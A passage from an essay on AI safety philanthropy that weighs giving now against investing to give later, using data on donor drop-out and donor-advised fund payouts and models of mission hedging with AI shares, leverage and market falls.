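Kaufman's argument is strongest for work that helps the field to use more money later. Training programmes, new organisations and the first year of a promising founder's salary all fit, provided they have time to grow before the large sums arrive. GiveDirectly, a charity outside AI safety that sends cash by mobile phone, has spent months looking for obstacles to growing quickly. One was that many recipients had no phone, so this year it secured money to build a supply chain for phones that cost about $15 each. A donor can ask an AI safety group what would stop it from growing quickly. It may lack an operations manager, an office or a second person who can supervise new researchers.

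People who advise donors belong in the same category. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. New donors who find no good advice may leave their money in donor-advised funds for years. Advisers hired in December will have a few months to learn the field before the main lock-up ends in May, while those hired next autumn will start after thousands of employees have begun to decide.

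Research groups that Anthropic's staff are likely to fund should also get gifts now if they are short of money this year, as in the $20,000 example. If a group already has enough for 2027, another gift mostly adds to its reserve, and the donor could use the money better elsewhere.

The expected money matters little for groups it won't reach, such as lobbying organisations and campaigns that oppose AI companies. With the same yearly figures for AGI and follow-through, waiting a year to fund one of these groups is better only if the investment returns more than about 25 percent. Giving now is therefore better than investing in a stock index, but a good investor could reasonably choose to wait, and a coming vote or election may matter more than this comparison. US law caps what each person can give to a candidate's campaign, so a thousand rich employees can't make an ordinary donor's contribution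 irrelevant as easily as they can in research.

Groups that new donors avoid can still gain indirectly. If Anthropic's staff take over funding a fellowship such as MATS, some of its earlier funders may give the money they save to METR or to a policy group that can't accept gifts from the industry. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and individual donors can make that switch more easily than Good Ventures can. Groups that most large funders avoid, such as PauseAI US, would gain the least.

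## Whether donors who wait go on to give

Anthropic's founders can withdraw their pledges, and a small donor who plans to invest now and give in 2030 can drop that plan even more easily. In the break-even rule, k is the chance that the donor carries out the plan. Nobody seems to have followed people who were investing to give and counted how many gave. The nearest evidence covers people who drifted away from effective altruism, people who promised to give a share of their income or wealth, and holders of donor-advised funds.

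### People who drift away

*Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* describes people in effective altruism whom one observer knew personally. About 16 gave half their income or did something equally demanding, and 22 gave about a tenth. Five years later, 9 of the 16 and 8 of the 22 were still at the same level. Most had been very confident that they would stay altruistic. Their reasons for changing varied, though many had started jobs, moved, married or had children. The sample is small, and about three quarters of the people who no longer gave half their income still gave a tenth.

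A 2020 review of six estimates suggests that people with closer ties to the community leave less often. About 10 of the 69 people at a 2014 retreat had dropped out six years later, but only one of the 24 who had spoken there. Losses were higher in the broader community. About 1,500 people answered a community survey in 2014, and 885 people in the 2018 survey said they had joined by 2014. That suggests 40 percent had left in four years, although some may have skipped the second survey.

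The reviewer guessed that about 10 percent of the most engaged people would become less involved within five years (about 2 percent a year), compared with 40 percent (about 10 percent a year) of people who had signed the Giving What We Can pledge but had few other ties. The reviewer assumed that the movement would survive in something like its 2020 form, and noted that it had not yet been through a major scandal. FTX collapsed two years later, so the guesses may be too low. But people who leave a community can still give away the money they set aside.

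### How many pledgers keep giving

Giving What We Can has more data, because people who pledge a tenth of their income can record their gifts with it. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that 59 percent record a gift in their first year. The share then falls quickly and levels off at about 28 percent. Whitfield's formula for the share after t years is

share recording a gift = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t

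After four years, about 30 percent of pledgers record gifts, half the starting share. Those who record gifts give about $8,500 a year on average, and in recent cohorts that amount has barely changed over time.

Pledgers don't have to report their gifts, and some who give never do. In the comments on *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, one person said they had kept the pledge for ten years while barely reporting anything. Whitfield therefore surveyed pledgers with no recorded gifts in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 28 of those 48 said they had given. Whitfield suspected that people who had given were more likely to answer, and so followed up with 50 who had not replied. Six reported an amount, and all six said they had given nothing to highly effective charities that year. Two others thought they had given something.

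If those six are typical of everyone who stayed silent, only about 40 percent of pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023, but six people is a very small sample. Most people who answered the follow-up said they planned to give later or had no income to give from, so some will probably start giving again.

Investing to give should be an easier plan to keep than the pledge, because the donor has to act only once, with money already set aside, while a pledger has to give out of income every year. But pledgers have an organisation that reminds them, and a person with a brokerage account usually doesn't.

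### What k does to the required return

If a donor abandons the plan with the same probability d each year, k is (1 − d)^T, and the yearly growth factor needed to make waiting worthwhile is multiplied by 1/(1 − d). The table shows the result for a four-year wait. The third column assumes that only drop-out reduces the value of waiting. The next column adds the q implied by the Metaculus median, and the last uses the pessimistic combination, in which a later dollar also does half as much good.

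| Yearly drop-out (d) | k after four years | Return needed to offset drop-out alone | Return needed if q = 0.5, v = 1 | Return needed if q = 0.6, v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 19% | 35% |
| 2% | 0.92 | 2% | 21% | 38% |
| 5% | 0.81 | 5% | 25% | 42% |
| 10% | 0.66 | 11% | 32% | 50% |
| 16% | 0.50 | 19% | 42% | 61% |

Giving What We Can's own rough estimate of drop-out in 2014 was 5 percent a year. A stock index that returns 8 percent would slightly more than offset that, but it would not offset a drop-out rate of 10 percent. The last row roughly matches the halving in Whitfield's data. Even so, drop-out matters less to the choice than q and v do, unless the donor is new to giving or the decision is already close.

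A constant rate is too simple, because people who stop giving tend to stop early. In Whitfield's formula, the share of pledgers who record gifts halves in the first four years and then falls by less than a tenth over the next six. In an earlier analysis of Giving What We Can's records, the estimated loss after the initial drop was roughly 2 to 6 percent a year. A person who has given regularly for a decade could reasonably use a rate in that range, while someone who has never made a large donation should probably use 10 percent or more.

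Fast AI progress could also lower k, because donors who lose their jobs to AI may need the savings themselves.

### Why the rich give slowly

Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge, which began in 2010, promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or at death. The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) calculates each signer's gifts as a share of those gifts plus remaining wealth. Among living Americans who signed in 2010, only Laura and John Arnold had passed half. Thirty-two of the original American signers were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had nearly quadrupled.

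Living signers can still keep their promise through their wills, so the record of those who have died is more informative. Eight of the 22 who have died had given away at least half, though some estates were still unsettled. The institute campaigns for higher taxes on wealth and has a reason to stress the failures. But its method makes the signers look more generous, because it counts money as given once it reaches their own foundations. About 80 percent of the original signers' donations went to private foundations, which can take decades to spend the money.

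Bridgespan, a nonprofit that advises donors and charities, has studied the same gap. In *Slow Philanthropy*, Bradach (2026) reports that American households with at least $500 million give away about 1.2 percent of their assets a year. That rate has held steady as their wealth has grown, so they give more than they used to, but still far less than many of them say they want to give. By the institute's measure, a donor who gives 1.2 percent a year, and whose fortune still grows by 8 percent a year after those gifts, will have given away only about a tenth of it after twenty years.

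Bradach, who co-founded Bridgespan, blames slow philanthropy on social norms, the way donors organise their giving, and other obstacles they don't always notice. He offers no firm remedy and says he is humbled by how little anyone understands about what gets even committed people to give more. He also expects some readers to dispute that philanthropy is slow.

*AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (Allardice and Goldberg, 2026), by the heads of GiveDirectly and Founders Pledge, describes how delay begins for people who have just become rich. Some feel overwhelmed by the choice and go back to work, and others give to the first credible group that makes a good pitch. Many open a donor-advised fund, take the tax deduction and put off deciding where to give the money. Both organisations would benefit if the money moved faster, but the account fits Bradach's figures.

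Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) predicts that AI donors will behave much like earlier ones. It quotes a journalist's claim that MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney are almost the only major billionaires who have consistently given away at least 10 percent of their fortunes a year. Moskovitz and Tuna appear to be giving well above that rate this year.

### How quickly donor-advised funds pay out

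Sponsors of donor-advised funds (DAFs) must hold the money for charity, but US law sets no minimum yearly payout. According to figures quoted in TaxProf Blog's *The DAF Boom, in Political Context*, these funds granted $64.9 billion in fiscal 2024, or 25 percent of what they held a year earlier. Adding that year's new contributions to the denominator lowers the rate to about 19 percent. *Calculating DAF Payout and What We Learn When We Do It Correctly* argues that the industry's usual method overstates the true rate by more than half, and that transfers between DAFs inflate the total.

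The typical account pays out even more slowly. The Donor Advised Fund Research Collaborative's *The National Study on Donor Advised Funds* (2024) examined 57,539 accounts at 111 sponsors between 2014 and 2022. The median account paid out 9 percent a year, and the mean payout rate was 18 percent. Twenty-two percent of accounts made no grants from 2020 to 2022. By the third year after opening, 54 percent of accounts had granted more than half of their first contribution. By the eighth year, 58 percent had granted all of it.

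The sponsors took part voluntarily, and some left out accounts that had closed, which makes payouts look slower than they are. Daniel Heist, one of the researchers, said in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Valuable Insights into Donor-Advised Funds with Dr. Daniel Heist, Part 3* that inactive accounts tend to be new and small, and that almost all sponsors have rules to keep accounts from sitting idle too long. Many holders never meant to give quickly, so a low payout doesn't always mean they failed to follow through.

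After three years, 46 percent of donor-advised fund (DAF) accounts still hold at least half of their first contribution, which is a concern for a donor who expects AGI around 2030. The money will almost certainly reach some charity eventually, so a DAF removes most of the risk that the donor will spend it on themselves. However, they may still decide too late.

Payout rates also affect v for other donors. The estimate that Anthropic's staff could bring AI safety $1.3 billion a year assumes they pay out a tenth of the money annually. At 1.2 percent, the field would get about $160 million in the first year, and at 25 percent, about $3.3 billion. Slow giving by others makes waiting more attractive, but a donor who waits for that reason needs grounds to expect to give faster than they do.

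### Ways to bind a future self

Putting money into a DAF is the most common way to make a plan hard to reverse, because the donor can't take the money back and the sponsor has full legal control of it. According to the National Philanthropic Trust, a DAF sponsor, grants must go to qualified charitable recipients. That rules out election campaigns, direct payments to individual researchers, and lobbying groups without charitable status, but charities that do some lobbying are eligible. TaxProf Blog quotes an analysis in which nearly 6 percent of DAF payments went to charities that lobby or have a related group involved in campaigns, compared with 3.6 percent of payments from other sources.

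Suppose a DAF raises a donor's k over four years from 0.81 to 1. Suppose also that there is a one in four chance that the best use of the money in 2030 will be something a DAF can't fund, and that it will do twice as much good as the best thing a DAF can fund. Money in the DAF then does one unit of good, and money in the donor's own account does 0.81 × 1.25, or about 1.01. With these invented numbers, the donor gains nothing by using the DAF. A donor who cares mainly about elections or lobbying should keep the money out of a DAF, while one who would fund research charities anyway gives up little by using a DAF.

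A donor could instead endow a foundation whose independent trustees choose the grants. This protects the plan if the donor loses interest, but the trustees may change their minds too, and the foundation would face the same limits on lobbying as Good Ventures. US private foundations must distribute at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but one that earns 8 percent and distributes only the minimum keeps growing, so the rule does little to get the money distributed before AGI.

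A public pledge leaves the donor free to give to anything, but no one enforces it. It still seems to influence some people. Whitfield estimates, from pledgers' answers about what they would have done otherwise, that about a third of pledge donations happen only because of Giving What We Can. Whitfield acknowledges that people find that question hard to answer.

A donor can schedule automatic payments of a fixed sum to a named charity every January until the money runs out, so that giving continues unless the donor acts to stop it. Money given earlier misses some investment growth, and the payments go on even if the charity no longer needs them. The donor can cancel at any time, which preserves flexibility but weakens the commitment.

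### When a change of mind is no loss

Some people stop giving because they have learned something. A donor may conclude in 2029 that another cause is more important, and a commitment device that forces the money into AI safety would then do harm in the donor's own view. One commenter on Giving What We Can's figures had decided to fund unusual one-off projects instead of registered charities, and such gifts may not appear in the organization's records. The 2020 review deliberately didn't judge whether people had left for good or bad reasons.

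However, the reasons people cite for stopping are mostly about money and changes in their lives. Few seem to come from research into where to give, though nobody has counted. A donor who wants time to learn can make a binding commitment to an amount and a date while leaving the choice of charity open. A DAF with a self-imposed deadline comes close to this.

People who give early may also stop giving. Someone who gives $50,000 now and loses interest next year has still given the $50,000, so k applies only to money that a donor holds back. Future donations from salary are at risk whether the donor waits or not. Giving early might lower that risk, because donors who follow the projects they fund may stay interested, or raise it, because donors who have given away a large sum may feel they have done enough. More engaged people do stay longer, but the surveys can't show whether engagement is the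 cause.

Donors can also look at their own history. A donor who planned in 2022 to make a large gift by 2025, and did so, has good reason to use a high k.

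## Investing in AI companies while waiting to give

Donors who wait have to keep their money somewhere, and many AI safety donors already hold shares in AI companies. Some hope for profit because they think other investors underestimate AI and have underpriced the shares. Others hold them as a mission hedge, which can make sense even if the shares are fairly priced, provided they rise in the futures where a donation does the most good.

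### What interest rates suggest

The best-known test of whether investors expect AGI uses interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that short timelines should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation) whether AGI goes well or badly. EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect the available information. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die, so borrowers would have to pay savers more.

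The households described earlier, who discount later benefits by 2 percent a year and expect their incomes to grow by 2 percent, want a return of about 4 percent. If they expected growth of 20 percent, they would want about 22 percent. If they expected 2 percent growth but faced a 10 percent yearly chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, they would want about 14 percent. Real 30- to 50-year interest rates were far lower than either figure. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors are badly wrong.

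*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) takes the first view. In May 2023 the one-year real interest rate was 1.2 percent and the thirty-year rate was 1.6 percent. It calls these rates "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. A donor who agrees should expect no special profit from AI shares and has little reason to hurry to give.

There are several reasons to doubt that interest rates reveal whether investors expect AGI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth AI brings. If AI brought new goods, such as cures that nobody can buy today, people might want more money later, and rates need not rise much. An online commenter doubted that people who fear extinction would borrow and spend. People who plan for the futures in which they survive would keep saving. Even if rates are too low,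 a bet on rising rates is worth little if it pays out just before a catastrophe, so investors who expect AGI may leave rates where they are.

Later evidence suggests that investors do react to AI, but not in the direction that short timelines predict. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that US government bond yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading companies released new AI models. Yields were still lower 15 trading days later. In the paper's economic model, this means the releases made investors expect slower growth in consumption, or think extinction or extreme abundance less likely. Bond prices can't show whether investors were reassessing extinction or abundance, because money stops mattering in both.

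Fifteen falls of that size add up to about 1.8 percentage points in two years. That is a lot for long-term bonds, so other news or chance may explain part of the result. The falls also began before the releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that testers with early access may have traded on what they saw, but there could be another cause.

### What AI share prices already include

Low interest rates don't show that AI shares are cheap. Andrews and Farboodi note that AI companies could become very profitable by replacing workers at slightly lower cost, without raising growth much. A donor therefore has to look at how the shares themselves have performed. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) shows that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has outperformed the broader US market since 2015, by a widening margin from 2023. Anthropic's valuation rose about fivefold in the year before its listing,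 but part of that rise was new money from investors, and most people could not buy shares until the listing. The shares then fell in their first days of trading.

The LessWrong writer who estimated this year's AI safety giving claims that two hedge funds focused on AI had recently grown about fivefold a year. A commenter replied that one of them had grown far more slowly, and that neither could sustain that growth with much more money to invest. Even the undisputed gains show only that AI shares were underpriced a few years ago.

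The same writer expects further gains, reasoning that AI companies make up about 4 percent of the world's wealth and could reach 60 percent by the time superintelligence arrives. An average AI investment would then grow 15-fold as a share of world wealth. This is at the low end of the 10- to 100-fold range that Forethought reports from MacAskill and Davidson's conversation.

If AI companies will end up with either 60 percent of all wealth or nothing, a current price of 4 percent of all wealth implies that investors see a one in 15 chance of the high outcome. A donor who thinks the chance is one in two should expect an average gain of 7.5 times. That donor disagrees enormously with the market and needs some reason to think they know better. The gain would also be smaller than this because part of the 60 percent would go to private companies that outsiders can't buy, and to investors who supply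 new money later.

AI shares might even be expensive, according to Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, because people who fear losing their income to AI may buy them as insurance. In Chen's model, there is a 1 percent chance each year of a sudden AI advance that raises total consumption by half but cuts the typical household's by a quarter. AI companies' dividends then rise 3.2-fold, and other companies' only 1.2-fold. Because AI shares pay most when households are short of money, investors in the model pay roughly twice as much for each dollar of AI companies' dividends.

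Investors who value AI shares as insurance will pay more for them and accept a lower average return, so a donor who buys at the same price accepts that lower return too. Chen chose most of the model's inputs instead of estimating them, and had AI agents work out the model and write most of the text from an outline. Chen acknowledges mathematical errors in the preface. The result is a possible explanation for high share prices, but expectations of faster profit growth could explain them equally well.

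### Where mission hedging comes from

Mission hedging began as a response to campaigns that urged foundations to sell their shares in oil and tobacco companies. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, proposed that a foundation might do better by buying more of these shares. In the model, a foundation divides its money among assets. A shock then changes both the value of those assets and the amount of some harmful activity, such as smoking. The foundation spends the resulting funds to reduce the harm.

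A foundation that fights lung cancer could hold tobacco shares. If more people smoke than expected, the shares rise and the foundation has more to spend. This helps only if a dollar also does more good when the problem is worse. That is true of an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed share of smokers to quit, because it gets more people to quit when there are more smokers. It is also true of protecting a habitat, if losing the last piece does far more damage than losing the first. Ordinary investors diversify to avoid risks specific to one company, but a mission hedger wants some of those risks when they move with the problem.

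Hauke Hillebrandt brought the idea into effective altruism and extended it to other causes, including AI, and to career choice. In his climate example, a $1 million endowment in oil shares earns $10,000 if the world warms by 1 degree and $60,000 if it warms by 4. An ordinary portfolio earns $50,000 either way. He assumes $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life in the mild case and 100 in the severe one. If the two cases are equally likely, the oil shares pay for an average of 3,050 healthy years and the ordinary portfolio for 2,750, although the oil shares earn $15,000 less on average.

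Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that this is "a specific strategy for specific foundations". It suits a donor committed to one problem, because someone who switches from AI safety to another cause loses the benefit of the hedge.

### The arithmetic for AI shares

Let W be the donor's wealth when they give and V the good that each dollar then does. The expected good is

E[W×V] = E[W]×E[V] + Cov(W,V)

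E is the average over possible futures. The covariance, Cov(W,V), is positive when wealth and the value of a dollar tend to be high in the same futures, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. An investor who only wants money looks at E[W], while a mission hedger also looks at the covariance.

In a simple example, AI is equally likely to progress quickly or slowly. An AI share returns 4 times its price in the fast world and 0.5 times in the slow world, while a plain fund returns 2.25 times in both. The two investments therefore have the same average return and differ only in how their returns covary with AI progress. A dollar does one unit of good in the slow world.

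| Good per dollar in the fast world | AI share | Plain fund | Covariance for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.25 | 4.50 | +1.75 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | −0.44 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.13 | −0.88 |

In the top row, the share does more good than the fund because the donor is rich when money does the most good. In the third row, other donors' AI wealth has lowered the value of a dollar in the fast world to 0.5, so the fund does more good. In the bottom row, the share's gains arrive too late to matter in the fast world, and the donor would rather have had the money in the slow world.

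A high enough return can make up for a bad hedge. If the value of a dollar in the fast world is 0.5, the share does as much good as the fund when it returns 5.75 times the investment in the fast world instead of 4 times. So a donor who is confident that the market underprices AI might buy the shares even if they expect a dollar to do less good when the shares pay off.

Whether a dollar does more good in the fast world depends on how much the need for money grows compared with the supply. If everyone who funds AI safety held only AI shares and gave the same fraction of their wealth in both worlds, funding would be eight times as large in the fast world as in the slow one. At η = 1, the hedge would then help only if the need were more than eight times as great. If funders held half their wealth in AI shares and half in the plain fund, the need would have to be more than about 2.3 times as great.

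The promised Anthropic and OpenAI money suggests that the supply of AI safety funding will closely follow the price of AI shares, which counts against hedging. But rich donors give slowly, and advanced AI might arrive before they have given much. Hedging also looks better for work that this money is unlikely to reach, such as lobbying or campaigns against AI companies. A supporter of PauseAI US therefore has more reason to hold AI shares as a hedge than a supporter of MATS does.

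### How much hedging Dickens's model supports

Dickens turned the idea into a model of how to divide a portfolio. He calls the general strategy mission-correlated investing, because for some causes a donor would want more money when things go well. If the value of a dollar rises in proportion to AI progress, the best share of wealth to put into the hedge is

hedge share = ρ × σ_AI / (η × σ_h)

Here the hedge is the part of an AI investment that moves independently of the wider market, and ρ is its correlation with AI progress. σ_AI and σ_h measure how much AI progress and the hedge's returns vary from year to year. With ρ = 0.2, σ_AI = 14 percent, σ_h = 20 percent and η = 2, the hedge should be 7 percent of wealth. If ρ rises to 0.5 and σ_AI to 20 percent, it should be 25 percent.

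Those are ultimate targets. In *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, Dickens asks where a donor should put the next dollar while most of their money is still poorly invested. He compares buying AI shares with buying a diversified portfolio and borrowing to raise its return. The answer depends mainly on how erratic AI progress is and how closely AI shares follow it.

| Yearly variation in AI progress | Lowest correlation at which the hedge wins |
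|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | None that is plausible |

Dickens's estimates of the variation ranged from about 4 to 20 percent, depending on whether he used industry revenue, test scores or forecasts. The correlations he found were low. An index of semiconductor companies had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI tests from 2008 to 2021, barely higher than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. He thought there was a 70 percent chance that AI safety donors should not hedge at the margin.

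The comparison relies on borrowing, which most small donors avoid. Dickens thinks investors who can't borrow should probably hedge at the margin, so his main conclusion may not apply to them. His data also end in April 2022, when AI was a small part of the business of companies such as Google. Investors can now buy shares in Anthropic, which does little except build AI, so its share price may follow AI progress much more closely.

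Dickens also tested a model in which money grows until AGI arrives and each dollar has a small chance of solving the safety problem. Hedging lost in that model with every reasonable input he tried. His general model ignores what other donors own, which also counts against hedging. Much of the field's expected money is in AI shares, so a small donor who holds something else makes the field's combined wealth less dependent on those shares.

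### Whether buying shares speeds up AI

Some donors worry that by investing they would finance the companies they fear. Buying shares gives a company money only if the shares are newly issued, as in a private funding round or a listing. Buying them from another investor may still push the price up a little, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money and makes its employees' shares more valuable.

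Roth Tran reviewed the evidence and found that such effects are small. In one model, a polluter cleans up only if investors who object to it make up at least 20 percent of all investment in it. When pension funds announced that they were selling shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa, only the first announcement clearly lowered share prices. Studies of investment in general find that, after accounting for a company's prospects, its share price has little influence on how much it invests.

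However, some of the research she cites finds a stronger influence at companies that depend on selling new shares, a description that fits AI companies better than tobacco companies.

If a donor buys $50,000 of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion, and extra demand for 1 percent of the shares raises the price by 1 percent, the purchase raises the price by about one part in 30 million. If the company then sells $50 billion of new shares, it collects about $1,700 more, or three cents for each dollar the donor invested. By this rough estimate, the harm would outweigh the eventual gift only if a dollar for an AI company did about 30 times as much harm as a dollar for AI safety does good. The assumed price response is a guess, and a much larger one would change the conclusion.

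Christiano (2019), in *Analyzing divestment*, argues instead that selling shares in harmful companies can be a cost-effective way to reduce their activity. An investor with a well-balanced portfolio loses almost nothing by selling the first dollar of one company's shares, so selling is worthwhile even if it affects the company only slightly. The cost rises as the investor sells more and gives up diversification. This is a good reason not to hold extra AI shares for a small expected benefit, but a weaker one for someone who expects the shares to multiply in value.

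Early private investment can help a company more than buying listed shares does, because a young company may have few other sources of money. Critics have argued that Anthropic would have had a harder start without early backing from people concerned about AI safety, including Moskovitz and Tallinn. One reply is that prominent AI founders have no trouble finding investors. This dispute largely doesn't apply to donors who buy listed shares today.

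### Conflicts of interest

One critic in an online discussion compares AI safety donors who hold AI shares to climate donors who hold oil shares, and says the AI safety donors should sell. The critic worries mostly that donors who gain from rising AI shares may find reasons to sell later, to believe in longer timelines or to doubt that a pause could work.

Holding the shares in a donor-advised fund or a foundation reduces the conflict of interest because the donor can no longer keep the gains, but the donor will still want the fund to grow. Writing down in advance when to sell makes it harder to rationalize a change of plan later.

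Owning AI shares is a more serious problem for people whose advice others rely on, such as model evaluators, policy advisers and grantmakers. It could discredit their work, and their donations would never make up for that loss. A donor who works as a shop assistant or engineer faces little of this risk. Even someone who avoids AI shares on principle probably owns some through a stock index fund.

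Appearances matter less to wealthy foundations because many of them have no donations to lose through bad publicity. Roth Tran found that 64 percent of US private foundations accepted no donations in 2011. Charities that campaign on AI do need donations and public trust. If one of them held its reserve in AI shares, it would have to explain why, and many people wouldn't accept the explanation.

### Whether the shares rise at the right time

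AI share prices follow expected profits, which don't always rise and fall with the danger from AI. For example, an alarming accident could bring new rules that push the shares down. Governments might also seize windfall profits, and competition or better AI from elsewhere might destroy a particular company. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* lists both possibilities among the reasons share prices are hard to interpret. Holding shares in many AI companies protects against one company's failure, but not against regulation or seizure of profits across the whole industry.

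Roth Tran suggests that a foundation can also invest in companies that gain value as the problem worsens but don't cause it, such as a maker of medical devices for smokers. Hillebrandt replied that these companies' value is less closely tied to the problem than that of the companies causing it. For AI, shares in electricity producers might work, though they would probably follow AI progress less closely than shares in AI companies.

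Hillebrandt also warned that the value of a donated dollar may rise and then fall as a problem gets worse. AI shares could then keep climbing after it is too late for donations to do much. In the two-world example, this moves the donor from the top row of the table towards the bottom one. Dickens thinks a jump in the pace of AI progress could justify hedging, but only if the transition is slow and the jump comes well before AGI, so that the donor has time to sell and the funded work has time to take effect.

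The difficulty of selling private shares already affects some donors. An early Anthropic investor, asked online about taking profits, said illiquidity was a big constraint on their giving and that investing in startups to donate the gains works badly if AI timelines are very short.

Some donors buy listed shares because they think other investors underestimate AI. The shares are easy to sell, but these donors profit only when other investors change their minds, and the longer that takes, the less time is left to use the money. If it takes a year longer than the donor hoped, the chance that the money arrives before AGI falls by another 16 percent, based on the Metaculus median.

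## Concentration, leverage and when to sell AI shares

A donor who buys AI shares while waiting to give has to decide how much of their money to put into them, whether to borrow to buy more, and when to sell. Financial advisers usually tell individuals to spread their savings widely and avoid debt. Several writers in effective altruism have argued that donors can reasonably take more risk.

### Why donors might accept more risk

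People are careful with their own savings because losing half of them hurts more than gaining half helps. A small donor's gift is a tiny part of what a cause receives, so a gift twice as large does almost twice as much good. Dickens (2020), in *How much leverage should altruists use*, considers a donor with $1 million and a cause with $1 billion. Assuming logarithmic utility (η = 1), an even chance of $2 million or nothing is worth as much to the cause as a certain $999,500. Dickens guesses that most people would trade the same gamble with their own money for a certain $50,000 to $300,000.

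This reasoning fails if other donors' money rises and falls with the small donor's. Christiano (2013), in *Risk-aversion and investment (for altruists)*, observed that people who are 50 percent richer tend to give about 50 percent more. Charities therefore have more money when markets do well, which is also when the small donor is richer.

Suppose AI shares are equally likely to double or halve, for an average gain of 25 percent, while cash keeps its value. At η = 1, the good a small gift does is proportional to its size divided by everyone else's money. The table shows the average good it does, where 1 is the good it would do if neither the donor nor anyone else held AI shares.

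| Share of other donors' wealth in AI shares | Donor holds AI shares | Donor holds cash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Half | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.25 |

A donor should buy AI shares if no other donor owns them, but does better with cash if the other donors own only AI shares, because cash is worth most after a crash, when the field is short of money. AI safety is closer to the second case. On the estimates given earlier, Anthropic shares alone may supply well over half of the money the field expects.

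In 2013 Christiano still favoured risky investments, because shares had returned about 3 percentage points a year more than safe bonds and he suspected that altruists invested as cautiously as everyone else. Donors to AI safety now take too much investment risk instead.

Trammell's *Against much financial risk tolerance* makes a similar argument about startups. Founders can't easily spread their risk, so other donors to the same causes should invest especially cautiously to offset it. In one of his examples, the best mix for the whole group would be 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds if nobody had a startup. Once startups make up 30 percent of the group's wealth, everyone without one should hold only bonds. Anthropic's founders and staff are like the startup founders, and most small donors are like the others in the group.

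A critic of Trammell's post replied that charities' needs follow the stock market much less closely than an investor's own income does, which would justify more risk. That is a good reply for global health but a weaker one for AI safety, where the main funders own AI shares. The critic also accepted another argument for risk, that a donor who supports several causes can move to the next one when the first has plenty of money. Someone committed only to AI safety can't do this.

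### What borrowing does to growth

Suppose a donor holds L dollars of shares for every dollar of their own. When L is above 1 they borrow the difference, and when it is below 1 they keep the rest in cash. Let f be the interest rate, m the average yearly return on the shares and s their volatility, meaning how much the return varies from year to year. The donor's money then typically grows at the rate

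g = f + L(m − f) − L²s²/2

The first two terms give the average return. The last term is a penalty for volatility, because gains and losses multiply. A fund that gains 50 percent and then loses 50 percent has an average return of zero but only 75 percent of its money left. Doubling L doubles the extra return but quadruples the penalty.

The table compares an AI share (m = 25%, s = 50%) with a broad stock fund (m = 8%, s = 16%). The interest rate is 5%.

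| L | Typical growth, AI share | Typical growth, stock fund |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 6.2% |
| 0.8 | 13.0% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| 1.6 | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| 2 | −5.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | −47.5% | 2.5% |

Growth is fastest at L = (m − f)/s², which is 0.8 for the AI share. So even a donor who expects a return of 25 percent a year would grow their money fastest by keeping a fifth of it in cash.

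At L = 2, the donor's money grows sixfold on average over four years, but the typical donor loses 18 percent. About 16 percent of donors would reach the average, and about 40 percent would lose more than half their money. A donor whose gifts had no diminishing returns would care only about the average and would borrow as much as possible. With diminishing returns, the best L is (m − f)/(ηs²), which is 1.6 at η = 0.5 and 0.4 at η = 2. If other donors hold the same shares, the donor should use the η of the whole field, even if their own gift is small.

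Dickens used the same kind of formula and suggested that philanthropists might hold investments worth two to three times their own money, and perhaps much more. In theory, the best leverage was about ten for a low-volatility, widely diversified portfolio and about eight for a mix of two strategies he favoured. In a later reply he agreed that eight "does not seem reasonable". Real markets crash more often than the formula assumes, and borrowers pay more than the safe interest rate. Nobody knows m or s in advance. If the AI share's true average return is 15 percent, a donor who chose L = 0.8 would typically do no better than by holding cash.

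Dickens also relayed an argument for borrowing to invest when young. Someone with $10,000 in savings who will save another $90,000 from their salary might want 60 percent of the total in shares. To hold that much now, they would need to borrow $50,000. If the shares then fell by half, the investor would owe $20,000 more than they owned. The book Dickens took this from recommends borrowing no more than a dollar for each dollar of one's own. AI weakens the argument further, because the salary that is supposed to repay the loan may be at risk too.

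### Margin calls and the falls of November 2026

A broker who lends an investor money to buy shares can demand more cash if the shares fall, which is known as a margin call. If the investor can't pay, the broker sells the shares. Falls in AI shares have often been large enough to cause margin calls. Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips that AI companies use, lost about two thirds of its value between late 2021 and October 2022.

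Nvidia's fall in autumn 2026 was smaller but much faster. Its shares closed at a record $239.24 on 6 October, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% in Steepest Drop Since April 2025*, and were trading 23 percent lower on 5 November. By 20 November they were down 47.5 percent, as Bomey (2026) reports in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. Over the same period, the Nasdaq index fell 17.9 percent and the S&P 500 11.6 percent.

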